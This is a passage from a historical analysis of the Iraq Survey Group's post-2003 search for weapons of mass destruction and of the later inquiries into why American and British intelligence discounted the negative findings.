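The Pentagon and the CIA created the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) in May 2003 to replace these efforts. Keith Dayton, an army general, ran it. David Kay, who had led the second nuclear inspection team in 1991, directed the weapons investigation until January 2004, when Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, took over.

By October 2004 the group had about 1,750 American, British and Australian staff. About 750 worked in Iraq and almost all the others in Qatar, where linguists went through captured papers. These figures come from the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005), the record of a 6 October 2004 hearing. The search had cost $300 million by October 2003, according to the Mail & Guardian's *‘There are no shining weapons’* (2003), and The Daily Star's *No WMDs found in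 Iraq* (2003) reported that the Bush administration was asking for another $600 million. At the 2004 hearing Senator Edward Kennedy cited press reports that put the cost at more than $900 million.

The ISG's main advantage over UNMOVIC was access to people. Only 14 Iraqis had agreed to private interviews with UNMOVIC. By late September 2004 the ISG had carried out 4,100 debriefings, visited 1,200 sites and scanned more than 40 million pages of documents. It held many senior officials at a camp beside Baghdad airport and could question them repeatedly, set them written "homework" and confront them with captured papers. When interrogators showed Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan a document about his role in allocating oil contracts, he described the corruption in detail.

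American forces captured Saddam Hussein on 13 December 2003. The FBI assigned him a single interrogator, an Arab-American agent with a background in homicide cases, who talked with him for several hours a day over several months. Saddam had little reason to be candid, but he cared about his reputation and knew that his lieutenants would give their own accounts if he stayed silent.

The ISG also examined Iraq's finances, since a secret weapons programme would have needed money. The oil ministry's records had survived in good order, and the ISG used them to work out what Iraq could afford and what its government chose to pay for.

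In other ways the ISG was in a worse position than UNMOVIC. Looters had stripped many sites before its teams arrived, and somebody had burned files and smashed computer drives. American officials suggested publicly that weapons technicians might stand trial, and many technicians then avoided the ISG. Few analysts knew Iraq, and many left just as they were learning their subject. Some Iraqis gave false tips in the hope of a reward. Some documents that looked important were forgeries, and Duelfer never learned where they came from. The group could travel without Iraqi officials' permission, but the insurgency made travel dangerous. Attacks killed four soldiers working with the group, and it stopped visiting sites in November 2004.

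### Kay's interim report and testimony

On 2 October 2003, after three months of work, Kay told three congressional committees that the ISG had found no stocks of weapons but could not yet say that none existed (Kay 2003, *Statement by David Kay on the Interim Progress Report*). He blamed this uncertainty on the regime's secrecy, the destruction of records, looting, the flight of some weapons staff, the small size of what he was looking for and the danger to his teams. He thought that even the bulkiest material might fit in a space little larger than a two-car garage.

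Iraq had about 130 ammunition depots, some covering more than 50 square miles, and the ISG had so far examined only about ten. The depots held an estimated 600,000 tons of munitions. Iraq had often left its chemical shells unmarked and stored them with ordinary ones. If a hidden batch was equally likely to be in any of the depots, searching ten of them had about an 8 per cent chance of finding it. The physical search therefore provided almost no evidence at that stage about whether old chemical shells remained.

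Kay did report "dozens of WMD-related program activities". These included undeclared laboratories in the Iraqi intelligence service, parts and papers from the old nuclear programme in scientists' homes, and a vial of live botulinum bacteria that a biologist had kept at his house. The White House listed these finds on 7 October in its *Global Message* (2003). The second item was "A live strain of deadly botulinum", but the opening summary does not mention that there was one vial. The message used the finds to argue that Iraq had breached Resolution 1441. The undeclared items supported that argument, but it did not bear on whether Iraq had the stockpiles.

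Kay presented many of his leads as provisional, and a further year of work weakened most of them:

| Kay's lead, October 2003 | The ISG's view in autumn 2004 |
|---|---|
| Secret intelligence service laboratories, suited to preserving biological weapons skills | They existed and Iraq had not declared them. Some sources described plans to make chemical agents there, but the ISG had no evidence of production |
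| One detainee's claim, later withdrawn, that Iraq had kept some Scud-type missiles | No evidence that it kept any after 1991 |
| Signs of interest from 2002 in restarting centrifuge work | No evidence of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme |
| Two trailers that might have been biological laboratories | The trailers were for making hydrogen |
| Secret designs for missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres | Confirmed, though none had reached production |

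Kay had asked for another six to nine months, but he concluded sooner that there was no stockpile and left Iraq in early December. On 28 January 2004, after resigning, he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we were almost all wrong", and included himself, as CBS News' *Kay* reports. According to The Washington Times (2004), he said the search had been intense enough to make it "highly unlikely" that Iraq had held large, deployed stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons. His judgment concerned the arsenal described in the October 2002 estimate and left open the possibility of a few forgotten shells.

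### Duelfer's conclusions

Kay's teams had begun by looking for the weapons American agencies expected, and many analysts kept going back to those pre-war assessments. When Duelfer took over, he told them the assessments were irrelevant, and that their job was to find out what Iraq had actually possessed and why Saddam Hussein had decided to keep or give up each kind of weapon. They plotted Saddam's decisions against UN votes, oil income and political events on a chart fifteen feet long.

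His report appeared on 30 September 2004. Its key findings, which open with *Regime Strategic Intent*, give a separate history for each programme:

| Programme | How and when it ended | What Iraq could still do in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Ended in 1991 | Little: the scientists' skills had been decaying for twelve years |
| Chemical | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of production afterwards | Make mustard gas in three to six months, and nerve agent within two years if it could import the ingredients |
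| Biological | Iraq destroyed the weapons in 1991 and 1992 and gave up the programme around the end of 1995 | Start an elementary programme within weeks or months |
| Long-range missiles | No Scud-type missiles kept after 1991 | Build missiles that exceeded the 150-kilometre limit, and design much longer-range ones |

The ISG therefore concluded that most of this work had ended before the inspectors left in December 1998. According to the October 2002 estimate, Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme at about that time.

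The ISG also agreed with the inspectors about the main pre-war clues. Duelfer judged that the aluminium tubes were most likely for rockets. He found some inconsistencies in that explanation, but not enough to suggest a nuclear purpose. The ISG found no evidence that Iraq had looked for uranium abroad after 1991. It investigated 11 depots that analysts had linked to chemical weapons and found plausible innocent explanations for what satellite images had shown there, including at al-Musayyib, the depot thought to have the strongest link. Duelfer told the senators that anyone who had spent time in Iraq would have known better than to tie the Samarra tankers to chemical weapons, since "the Iraqis could be selling ice cream out of those vehicles".

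The biological conclusions were less firm. The ISG judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of its 157 declared biological bombs, so the remains of up to 25 might still be undiscovered. It dug further at the destruction site and found nothing more. It thought that Iraq had "probably" destroyed its bulk agent too, but could not document this. The contents of any surviving bombs would probably have degraded.

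### Old shells and new missiles

Iraq did still have some chemical weapons, but those the ISG recovered came from stocks made before 1991. One was a partly filled nerve agent container from a 122-millimetre rocket, which an informant brought to the group about two weeks before the October 2004 hearing. In March 2005 Duelfer wrote in a note for the ISG that very few reports had led to old chemical munitions, all made before 1990. Most of the other reports were scams or mistakes.

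The inspectors' accounts should have led people to expect these finds. Iraq had made so many chemical munitions in the 1980s, and kept such poor records, that some were bound to turn up in ditches and depots even if every Iraqi official had told the truth about 1991, so a few corroded rounds were little evidence of whether the government had lied. A hidden arsenal would have included shells made after 1991, or large numbers of shells stored together and ready for use. Duelfer therefore denied only that "militarily significant" stocks remained, and he took the danger from the old shells seriously. The ISG found that insurgents were trying to recruit former chemical weapons experts, and it raided their suspected workshops during 2004.

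Iraq's missile work did violate UN restrictions, and it continued until the invasion. The ISG found plans or designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres and a cruise missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres. According to Kay, the engineers working on one of the ballistic missiles told Saddam Hussein in 2000 that they needed six years, and he demanded it in six months. Iraq also negotiated with North Korea, which was willing to cooperate despite knowing about the restrictions, but no North Korean missiles arrived before the war.

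UNMOVIC had missed most of this. In late 2002, before the cruise missile was ready, Iraq took apart the engine test stand so that inspectors would not find it. The inspectors could measure how far an Al Samoud 2 flew, but they evidently could not easily find undeclared designs on an engineer's computer. Those who had argued that inspectors could be fooled were therefore right about this programme. However, Iraq did little work on warheads for the missiles, and Duelfer believed that Saddam Hussein had decided not to go that far while sanctions lasted.

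### What Saddam Hussein intended

The report's first key finding was that Saddam Hussein wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons afterwards. He valued them because he believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground offensives in the 1980s, and that his chemical and biological weapons had kept the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991. But his priority in the 1990s was to get sanctions lifted. Inspectors would have ruined his chances of that if they had discovered a weapons programme, so he gave up the weapons and tried to keep the scientists.

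The evidence for this intention is mixed. Saddam Hussein asked an official in 2001 or 2002 how long it would take to make chemical weapons, and the official said six months for mustard gas. The budget of the commission that ran the state weapons industry grew from about $7.8 million in 1998 to $350 million in 2001, though much of this paid for conventional arms. Senior officials told the ISG that they assumed the programmes would resume once sanctions ended.

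But the ISG found no written plan to revive the programmes and no group of officials planning it. Duelfer's explanation was that Saddam Hussein's most sensitive decisions often went unrecorded and his subordinates survived by guessing what he wanted. In his article, Duelfer used the same saying about absent evidence as Rumsfeld, and it mostly holds here. If officials rarely wrote such plans down, failing to find one is only weak evidence that none existed. But the lack of records also means that the case that Saddam intended to revive the programmes depends heavily on what his subordinates believed he wanted, and some of his closest advisers had not even known whether he still had weapons.

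At the hearing, Senator Carl Levin, the senior Democrat on the committee, called this part of the report speculation. Duelfer replied that he had based it on first-hand interviews, including some with Saddam Hussein. The interviews support the view that Saddam Hussein wanted to keep the option, but they are weaker evidence of what he would have done with it and when. In any case, the American government had gone to war saying that the weapons already existed.

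### Why Iraq looked guilty

If Iraq had no weapons, it needed only to prove this to save itself, but its government did a poor job of trying. Duelfer said this also puzzled senior Iraqis.

Saddam Hussein wanted Iraq to seem better armed than it was partly because of Iran, which he regarded as his main enemy. In a speech in June 2000 he said in essence that Iraq could not give up its rifle and live by the sword while its neighbours kept rifles. When Duelfer's team asked what he had meant, he said he had been speaking to two audiences, one of them Iran, and had wanted to create the impression that Iraq had more weapons than it did. Duelfer thought this was one of his rare candid answers. Saddam's word alone would not be enough, because a defeated ruler might rather claim to have fooled the world than admit he misjudged it, but he gave the speech well before the war and it fits his explanation.

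Saddam Hussein wanted the Security Council to believe that he had disarmed and Iran to suspect that he had not. Iraq officially denied having the weapons throughout, so the ambiguity came from his occasional threatening speeches and his reluctance to let outsiders see everything. If Iraq had thoroughly demonstrated that it was defenceless, Iran would have seen this too.

Saddam Hussein also wanted something in return for cooperating, preferably the end of sanctions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some of his foreign policy advisers urged him to comply at once without negotiating, but he kept asking for concessions. Until the attacks, his strategy had been working. Foreign businessmen filled Baghdad's trade fair, and members of the Security Council were breaking their own embargo. He was slow to understand that the attacks had changed what the United States would tolerate.

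Iraqi officials were also hiding the missile designs and the intelligence service's laboratories, though not the weapons that the Americans and British suspected. Some scientists had kept nuclear documents or equipment at home, apparently on their own initiative, in the hope that the work would resume. Iraq had never admitted that one of its plants could make an ingredient of Scud fuel, because officials feared that inspectors would destroy the plant, which also supplied the explosives industry.

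Iraq's accounts of its anthrax were also false. After the war, staff from al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory, admitted that they had concealed details of how they moved and destroyed bulk agent in 1991. Iraq kept giving the UN information it knew to be untrue until the invasion, and those involved took several more months to confess. UNMOVIC was right to suspect that Iraq was not telling the truth about anthrax, and Blix was right to refuse to say that the anthrax still existed.

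Signs of concealment were therefore weaker evidence of weapons than they had seemed, because Iraq had other reasons to be secretive. It was hiding illegal missile drawings, poison laboratories that had experimented on people, billions of dollars in income from smuggled oil, and a false story about 1991 that nobody dared to correct.

Some Iraqis were deceived as well. Ministers avoided bringing Saddam Hussein bad news and often did not know what he had decided. Duelfer said that many Iraqis, including some in the intelligence service, were not sure whether special weapons existed. An Iraqi official could therefore have told a foreign spy in good faith that Iraq had them.

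### The trailers

American-led forces found two trailers carrying tanks and pipes in northern Iraq in the spring of 2003. The trailers seemed to match Curveball's story about mobile laboratories. Around the end of May, President Bush cited them as evidence that troops had found weapons of mass destruction. According to the Associated Press, the Pentagon and the American weapons hunters had both said that suspected laboratories did not count as weapons. Blix told the Council in June that the trailers did not match any vehicle Iraq had shown his inspectors, but that he could not judge them from published descriptions.

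In October 2003 Kay said that "nothing we have discovered rules out" using the trailers for biological weapons, but that they were not ideal for that or any other purpose his team had considered. According to Levin's *Statement of Senator Carl Levin at the Senate Armed Services Committee Hearing* (2004), by January 2004 Kay was reported to have said that the intelligence agencies now agreed the trailers were for hydrogen. Duelfer told the committee in October 2004 that they had "absolutely nothing to do with any biological weapons". At that hearing Levin recalled that Vice President Cheney had called them definitive evidence of an Iraqi weapons programme.

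Announcing the trailers as biological weapons laboratories was a mistake. An Iraqi army without biological weapons might well own trailers carrying hydrogen equipment. People who already believed Curveball found the match between the trailers and his story persuasive. But his story was also the reason they were looking for suspicious trailers, so they needed to check the equipment itself before treating it as confirmation.

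The ISG had disproved most of what Curveball said. Duelfer still would not rule out that Iraq had once had a mobile laboratory, because biological work needs few people and little space. In March 2005 he called an undiscovered mobile capability possible but "very unlikely".

### The Syria claim

Another explanation for the missing weapons was that Iraq had moved them to Syria before the invasion. In October 2003 Kay said that some weapons staff had crossed Iraq's borders and might have taken evidence or even materials with them. A year later Duelfer told the Senate that he could not yet say for certain whether anything had left the country. In his March 2005 note he wrote that the reports of such movements "remain unresolved", because violence had forced the ISG to suspend its inquiry. The addenda published that month include comments on the possible transfer to Syria, according to the *Comprehensive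 Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD*.

Iraq could have moved a small quantity of material over the border in a few lorries, and a search inside Iraq would never have found it. The claim that Iraq moved its weapons abroad is much less convincing for the stockpile that the intelligence agencies had described. It does not explain why the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) found no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical munitions after 1991 or had a biological programme after 1996. Moving a large stockpile would also have involved guards, drivers and commanders, some of whom the ISG would probably have questioned.

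### How Congress received the report

The Republican senators who questioned Duelfer most closely did not say that he had overlooked the weapons. John Warner, the committee's chairman, accepted that the ISG had found no stockpiles and emphasised Saddam Hussein's intentions and violations. John McCain said that every intelligence agency had made the same mistake, and that the country needed to find out "why we are all so wrong". Both men pointed out that sanctions had been weakening, and Duelfer agreed.

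Levin complained that since the invasion the administration had gone from talking about weapons to talking about programmes, then "program activities" and finally intentions. He was right that the claim had changed. Each version was easier to support than the last, and the later ones had better evidence, but that evidence did not show that Iraq had weapons.

Kennedy asked why the government was still paying for a "wild goose chase". Duelfer objected that his job had never been to find weapons. "My task was to find the truth," he said. According to Time's *U.S. weapons inspector David Kay testifies before the Senate*, the search officially ended on 12 January 2005.

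### What justified the conclusion

The ISG did not examine every bunker. According to its final report, Iraq's conventional arsenal was too large for this to be possible, so ISG teams concentrated on the most likely sites. Like UNMOVIC, the ISG could not have ruled out a stockpile on the basis of empty buildings alone.

The testimony counted for more. Suppose that twenty of the people the ISG questioned would have known about a stockpile in 2003, and that each had a one in ten chance of giving it away. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would talk is:

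**1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88, or 88 per cent**

The Iraqis questioned did not decide independently what to say, since many feared prosecution, and the ISG noticed that detainees tended to blame people who were dead or out of reach. But Iraqis had disclosed other secrets, including the botulinum vial, the missile designs and the lies about anthrax. These disclosures showed that questioning could uncover what Iraq had hidden, much as the IAEA's detection of medical isotopes had shown that its river survey worked. It would be odd if so many people had admitted these lesser secrets and none had admitted to hidden weapons. Duelfer likewise argued in March 2005 that, with such access to the people involved, somebody would probably have given a concrete indication of them.

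Even an 88 per cent chance of detection would not have convinced everybody. In the earlier illustration, an official who began 95 per cent sure of the weapons and kept trusting the intelligence was still 85 per cent sure after UNMOVIC's search. The ISG's questioning would leave that official about 41 per cent sure. An official who had stopped trusting the intelligence was already down to 41 per cent in March 2003, and would be about 8 per cent sure after the questioning. Officials therefore also needed to see why the original reports had been wrong, and the ISG explained the errors about the tubes, the lorries and the trailers.

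The ISG also found that Iraq had destroyed the weapons in 1991 and 1992 because it feared that inspectors would find them and prolong the sanctions. Hussein Kamel had said in 1995 that the weapons were gone. The excavated bombs and missile engines fitted his account, and officials with different interests now confirmed much of it. Before the war, doubters could say that the evidence for weapons was weak, but they had no good explanation for Iraq's behaviour.

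When Kennedy asked how likely it was that anybody would ever find a significant stockpile, Duelfer said "less than 5 percent". The chance that one existed could be slightly higher, because a stockpile might never be found. The Iraq Inquiry notes that his report allowed for a small possibility that weapons remained. Duelfer expected any surprise to be biological.

The ISG's negative findings were also easier to believe because they went against the interests of its employers. The CIA and the Pentagon ran the group, and both would have been relieved if it had found the weapons. Cheney had dismissed the IAEA in 2003 as an agency that always underestimated Saddam Hussein, but nobody could plausibly say that about Kay or Duelfer. Kay had expected to find weapons. Duelfer had expected a few missiles but no stocks of chemical or biological agents, partly because Iraq had been willing to discuss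 the inspectors' return.

Duelfer also insisted on publishing the evidence, over objections from officials who worried about exposing methods of evading sanctions or embarrassing other members of the Security Council. He thought people would doubt a secret report indefinitely. Readers who disliked his conclusions could examine the same records and, as he put it, connect the dots some other way.

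## 2004 to 2026: explanations of why the findings were discounted

By early 2004 few officials still expected to find stockpiles in Iraq, and the American and British governments had to explain why their intelligence agencies had been so sure the stockpiles existed. Official inquiries and scholars have studied that question ever since, but fewer have asked why almost four months of inspections did so little to change the agencies' minds. Some answers blame how analysts reasoned and others blame the politicians they worked for, and there is good evidence for both.

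### Four inquiries

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported on 9 July 2004 that the main judgments in the October 2002 estimate "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). Its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how committee staff tested those judgments. In October 2003 they asked the agencies for any intelligence that contradicted the agencies' view, such as signs that Iraq had given up biological weapons. The agencies replied in early November that they were working on the request and had meanwhile found six more volumes of material supporting their assessments. The contradictory material arrived later that month. The delay suggests that nobody had been keeping the contradictory evidence together.

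The committee's chapter on the UN inspectors covers whether the agencies had shared their lists of suspect sites. No chapter is devoted to whether the inspectors' results should have changed the estimate.

The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), published by Lord Butler's inquiry five days later, addressed the inspections directly. According to a press report reproduced by Global Policy Forum, a group that follows the work of the UN, the committee was surprised that no one reviewed "the quality of the intelligence" in early 2003. Butler therefore thought the empty sites should have led officials to doubt the sources who had named them, as well as to make a new estimate of Iraq's weapons.

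In March 2005 the WMD Commission, often called the Robb–Silberman commission after its chairmen, gave the fullest account of how American analysts treated evidence against their view. It accepted that Iraq's history made hidden weapons a reasonable hypothesis, and that only a handful of people around Saddam Hussein knew of some of his decisions to disarm. But it complained that the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", so that analysts in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. The commissioners acknowledged that American policy placed the burden of proof on Iraq, but said the intelligence agencies should have applied a more objective standard.

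The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that they could not imagine having concluded that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme unless a very well-placed and reliable human source had told them so. This amounts to assuming that no other method could have detected a programme. On that assumption, negative results from the IAEA's river sampling could not have changed the analysts' minds, however many samples it took.

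The agencies also had negative findings of their own. Between June 2000 and January 2003, American technical sensors, which measured such things as radiation and chemical traces, produced more than 1,000 reports on Iraq's suspected weapons. None gave a definitive sign of banned activity. The reports hardly affected the assessments, partly because analysts tended to discount whatever contradicted the prevailing view and partly because few of them understood this kind of intelligence. The sensors had serious limits in Iraq, so the reports were weak evidence, but analysts did not discount them for that reason.

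According to the commission, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said that without the aluminium tubes as evidence, they would not have judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The Energy Department had reached the same conclusion without relying on the tubes, so the "most agencies" cited in the estimate agreed for incompatible reasons. When the IAEA explained the tubes on 7 March 2003, it removed the evidence that the CIA regarded as indispensable, but the CIA issued no new judgment before the invasion.

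Britain's Iraq Inquiry reported in 2016 and published the Joint Intelligence Committee's (JIC's) assessments from 2000 to 2005 alongside its findings. Of the four inquiries, it was the most specific about what officials should have done, giving a date by which the JIC should have reviewed its judgments. It also faulted policymakers for never considering that Iraq might have no weapons. The two British inquiries held ministers and officials jointly responsible for the failure to review those judgments, while the American ones concentrated on the agencies.

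### The case for an honest mistake

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who had studied misperception in foreign policy for decades, gave the best-known defence of the view that the error was mainly one of reasoning. In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), a review of the 2004 and 2005 inquiries, he wrote that confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for an existing belief, was "rampant". He found that analysts had not tested alternative hypotheses and had ignored negative evidence. He also accused the inquiries of political bias and of relying too much on hindsight. He disclosed his ties to the agencies: he chaired a CIA panel on declassifying historical records and had led a small team that studied the lessons of the Iraq failure.

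Jervis thought that good analysis would mainly have made the agencies less confident and would not have led them to the truth, because Iraq had behaved like a country with something to hide. The WMD Commission came close to agreeing. It criticised analysts for never considering whether Saddam Hussein might have given up his weapons to escape sanctions, but doubted that considering this would have changed their conclusion.

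This argument is convincing for October 2002. A careful analyst who discarded Curveball's story and interpreted the aluminium tubes correctly could still have thought that Iraq probably had some chemical or biological weapons, as Blix did. The argument is less convincing for March 2003, because by then a careful analyst would also have had the inspectors' results and should have reversed the conclusion on the nuclear programme.

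Defenders of the agencies also point out that other countries' services believed Iraq had the weapons. But the WMD Commission found that those services had shared reports with one another, often without identifying the sources, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. President Jacques Chirac was one of the few leaders who noticed this, and Jervis cites Blix's recollection that Chirac spoke of intelligence services that "intoxicate each other".

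Some of the overconfidence came from routine practices. A newly assigned CIA analyst started by reading the office's finished assessments, and so learned its conclusions before seeing the field reports behind them. The WMD Commission found a similar effect in the President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles the president receives each morning. When a senior official asked a follow-up question, the answer was often written up as another article. An official with a strong interest in Iraq could therefore prompt a stream of articles that made the subject look better documented to their other readers.

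Jervis also recalls an earlier case in which analysts held a belief that evidence could not change. As unrest grew in Iran in 1978, American intelligence assumed that the Shah would crack down if the threat to him were serious. When he did not, analysts took this as a sign that he was in control. He fell a few months later. Nobody in Washington was planning a war that depended on the Shah seeming secure, so analysts can evidently make this kind of mistake without political encouragement.

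### The case for political pressure

Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, argued in a 2011 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) that politicians had much more to do with it. He defines politicisation as manipulating intelligence to reflect policy preferences. Officials sometimes bully analysts directly, but he thinks that over Iraq they mostly sent signals, repeating the same questions until some analysts suspected that they wanted a particular answer. He writes that American and British analysts suspected Iraq had kept some weapons but were candid about how little they knew until the middle of 2002, when policymakers began pressing them to join the consensus for action.

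Rovner also concludes that the inspectors' failure to find a revived weapons programme had "no apparent impact" on the agencies' analysis. He explains that once the agencies had published their estimates, changing them would have meant publicly admitting that the earlier work was wrong.

The British dossier of September 2002 shows how such a commitment came about. While officials were drafting it, Daniel Pruce of the prime minister's communications staff suggested issuing it in the JIC's name because this would make it "more interesting to the media". Another official wanted to include real intelligence with the identifying details blacked out. According to RFE/RL, Butler later found that the government's wish for a document to support its policy had "put a strain" on the JIC, though he found no intention to mislead. By February 2003, a JIC member who reopened the question would have cast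 doubt on a document that the committee had publicly endorsed and the prime minister had introduced.

Chaim Kaufmann, also a political scientist, emphasised threat inflation, or making a danger look greater than the evidence supports. In 2004 he argued that public debate in the United States had failed to correct the administration's claims, partly because the administration controlled which intelligence the public saw. His explanation fits the October 2002 estimate, whose public version left out most of the doubts, but it fits March 2003 less well, because by then anyone could read what ElBaradei had told the Security Council about the tubes and the Niger documents.

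The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the shift in the estimates during 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. It lists five signs of such influence: Vice President Cheney's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw intelligence, how quickly the agencies wrote the October estimate, the number of dissents in it, and a separate intelligence operation that political appointees had set up in the Pentagon.

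Some of these signs are weaker than others. The estimate was written quickly because Senator Richard Durbin asked for it on 9 September 2002 and wanted it within three weeks. The WMD Commission found that the chairman of the Senate committee had asked for a similar paper in July, but a CIA office had not passed the request to the officials who would have written it. The dissents show that some agencies were able to express disagreement. The Pentagon operation is stronger evidence, because its founders were reportedly dissatisfied with the professionals' cautious judgments.

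The main argument for pressure as an explanation is the timing. *System Failure or Sudden Shift?* (2004), a Carnegie Endowment commentary on the two inquiries of July 2004, objected that if poor methods were to blame, the assessments should have started to go wrong as soon as the inspectors left in 1998. Instead, they stayed fairly reasonable until 2002.

But the agencies had also received new evidence, even if it was bad. The CIA decided that the tubes were for centrifuges well before the period of pressure that Rovner describes, and analysts noticed the suspicious lorries a few months before that period began. Political influence is easier to suspect when a judgment changed without new evidence, as when the upper estimate of Iraq's chemical stock rose to 500 tonnes.

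The caveats missing from the public paper on Iraq's weapons were lost in editing rather than removed to deceive, though politics played a part. In May 2002 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which produces the intelligence agencies' joint estimates, for the paper. The council's staff worked on it alongside the secret estimate, and phrases such as "we assess" dropped out when they tried to make the two agree, without anyone needing to order the deletion. But the White House had commissioned a public case against Iraq months before anyone requested the secret estimate, which should have come first.

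### Did it start in the 1990s?

*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, an academic chapter on Iraq's nuclear disarmament, argues that American intelligence on Iraq had been "hyper-politicized" since the 1991 war. With the Soviet threat gone, the armed forces needed a new basis for planning and chose the ability to fight two regional wars at once, with Iraq as the model enemy. Both the Clinton and Bush administrations wanted Saddam Hussein gone, and in 1998 Congress made his removal official policy.

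The chapter's best evidence is what the CIA told Congress about the nuclear programme. In 1998, in the first of a series of public reports, the agency wrote that Iraq was still hiding documents and probably some equipment, but did not mention that the IAEA had dismantled the programme years earlier. Its reports during the Clinton years also left out Hussein Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Duelfer later wrote that the intelligence agencies knew the Clinton administration had a strong incentive to find Iraq in violation.

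This history helps explain why the prior belief that Iraq had hidden weapons was so strong in 2002. The IAEA's success in the 1990s should have weakened that belief in the case of nuclear weapons, but American agencies gave that success little weight. American policy also affected how Iraq behaved. Tariq Aziz told Duelfer that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. If cooperation could not end the sanctions, refusing to cooperate was weaker evidence of hidden weapons than American officials supposed.

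However, a bias that had been constant since 1991 cannot explain why the estimates became so much more alarming in 2002. It also does not fit easily with the agencies' judgment of December 2000 that Iraq had taken no major steps to revive its nuclear programme, an inconvenient thing to report about an official enemy. The chapter acknowledges that much of the record is still secret and that later releases may disprove its argument.

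### A strong belief or a settled decision

The two main explanations predict some of the same behaviour. An official who was honestly 95 per cent sure that Iraq had the weapons would have remained fairly sure after the inspections, and an official who had already decided on war would have dismissed the inspectors' findings. Looking at how people treated tests that could have undermined their case helps to distinguish the two explanations.

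The CIA tested whether Iraq still had weapons programmes by contacting thirty Iraqi weapons scientists through relatives living in the United States, whom it briefed on what to ask. According to *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, all thirty replied that Iraq had long since abandoned its programmes. The agency assumed they were lying and did not pass the reports to senior policymakers. A scientist might well lie to a relative out of fear, but there was no reason to ask when the agency would believe only those who said the programmes continued.

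Rovner tells a similar story about Naji Sabri, Iraq's foreign minister, whom French intelligence had recruited. Through intermediaries, Sabri reported that Iraq had no mobile biological laboratories and would need at least 18 to 24 months to build a crude nuclear warhead, even if it could import the material. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, spent months trying to follow this up. Headquarters refused one of his subordinates a meeting, and somebody told him, "It's about regime change." If the remark is accurate, it is the clearest sign that some CIA officials thought the decision had already been made, but it is a single remark reported by people who had lost an internal argument.

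Other evidence suggests that the belief was sincere. Jervis notes that while the agencies were writing the October estimate, a very well-placed source sent reports that Iraq had the weapons. The reports reassured the officials in charge and the top policymakers, although the CIA thought them too sensitive to show to the analysts. Jervis assumes that the administration believed in the weapons. His one reason for doubt is that American forces did not search carefully for them as they advanced through Iraq, although terrorists could have taken any unguarded stocks. He cannot explain this, but thinks the rest of the occupation points to incompetence.

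The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure, which is the strongest official support for the view that analysts made an honest mistake. Analysts told the commission without exception that they had not changed a judgment for political reasons. A CIA ombudsman who investigated complaints of politicisation had reached the same conclusion after confidential interviews. He also thought that analysts on Iraq had worked under more pressure than any others in the agency's history, though by pressure he meant the volume of work and the seniority of the people demanding it.

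The commission's finding is narrower than it sounds because it relies on analysts' own denials. Analysts who had bent their judgments would probably have denied it, and some might not have known. Their unanimity is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because they had all defended the same estimate and had the same reason to deny it. The commission described a "climate" in which some analysts felt that challenges to the accepted view would be unwelcome. One senior official told it that by the time of the estimate, analysts were becoming convinced that war was inevitable. Analysts also said that the prospect of troops facing these weapons had pushed them towards worst-case assumptions, which they did not disclose to readers.

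Neither American inquiry examined what political leaders did with the intelligence. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?* points out that the WMD Commission left the subject out. The Senate committee postponed its study of officials' public statements to a second phase, which it did not publish until June 2008. The committee also could not fully determine what the agencies had told the president, because the White House refused to let it see the President's Daily Briefs on Iraq. The finding of "no evidence of pressure" therefore meant only that analysts had not reported any, and it did not clear the White House.

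The CIA's conduct after the invasion is useful evidence because by then there was no war left to justify. An analyst who had gone to Iraq in 2003 came back convinced that Curveball was a fabricator. His office director accused him of "making waves", and the agency later asked him to leave the weapons analysis centre. A chemical weapons analyst who wanted to publish a reassessment said that he also had to leave. Managers worried about how a retreat would look to the CIA's leaders and to policymakers "downtown". The agency withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, but by March 2005 the centre had still not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological weapons. This fits Rovner's point that published judgments are hard to take back, and it can be explained without an order from above.

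Many senior policymakers probably believed in the weapons and had also settled on removing Saddam Hussein whatever the inspectors reported. A search is worth waiting for only if some possible result would change the decision. Suppose that a government is 95 per cent sure of the weapons and will go to war unless the probability falls below 10 per cent. A search that finds nothing can bring it below that line only if its detection probability is above:

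**1 − (0.111 ÷ 19) = 0.994, or 99.4 per cent**

No inspection of Iraq could have been thorough enough to meet this threshold. A government that held to it would have had no practical reason to revise its estimate or to ask its agencies to do so. Cheney's statements in March 2003 suggest that he was in roughly this position.

Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised force if it had received accurate intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. But Congress voted in October 2002, before the inspectors arrived, so the people most likely to change their minds had already decided.

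### How the agencies changed their methods

The first reforms dealt with sources. In September 2004 the CIA began describing its sources in more detail, to help analysts judge them and see whether several reports came from one person. Agencies that collect intelligence now had to verify the reliability of any source used in a national estimate, and the services that run human sources joined the drafting from the start. These changes would have made it harder for Curveball's story, or the one the DIA had already disowned, to reach the October estimate unchallenged.

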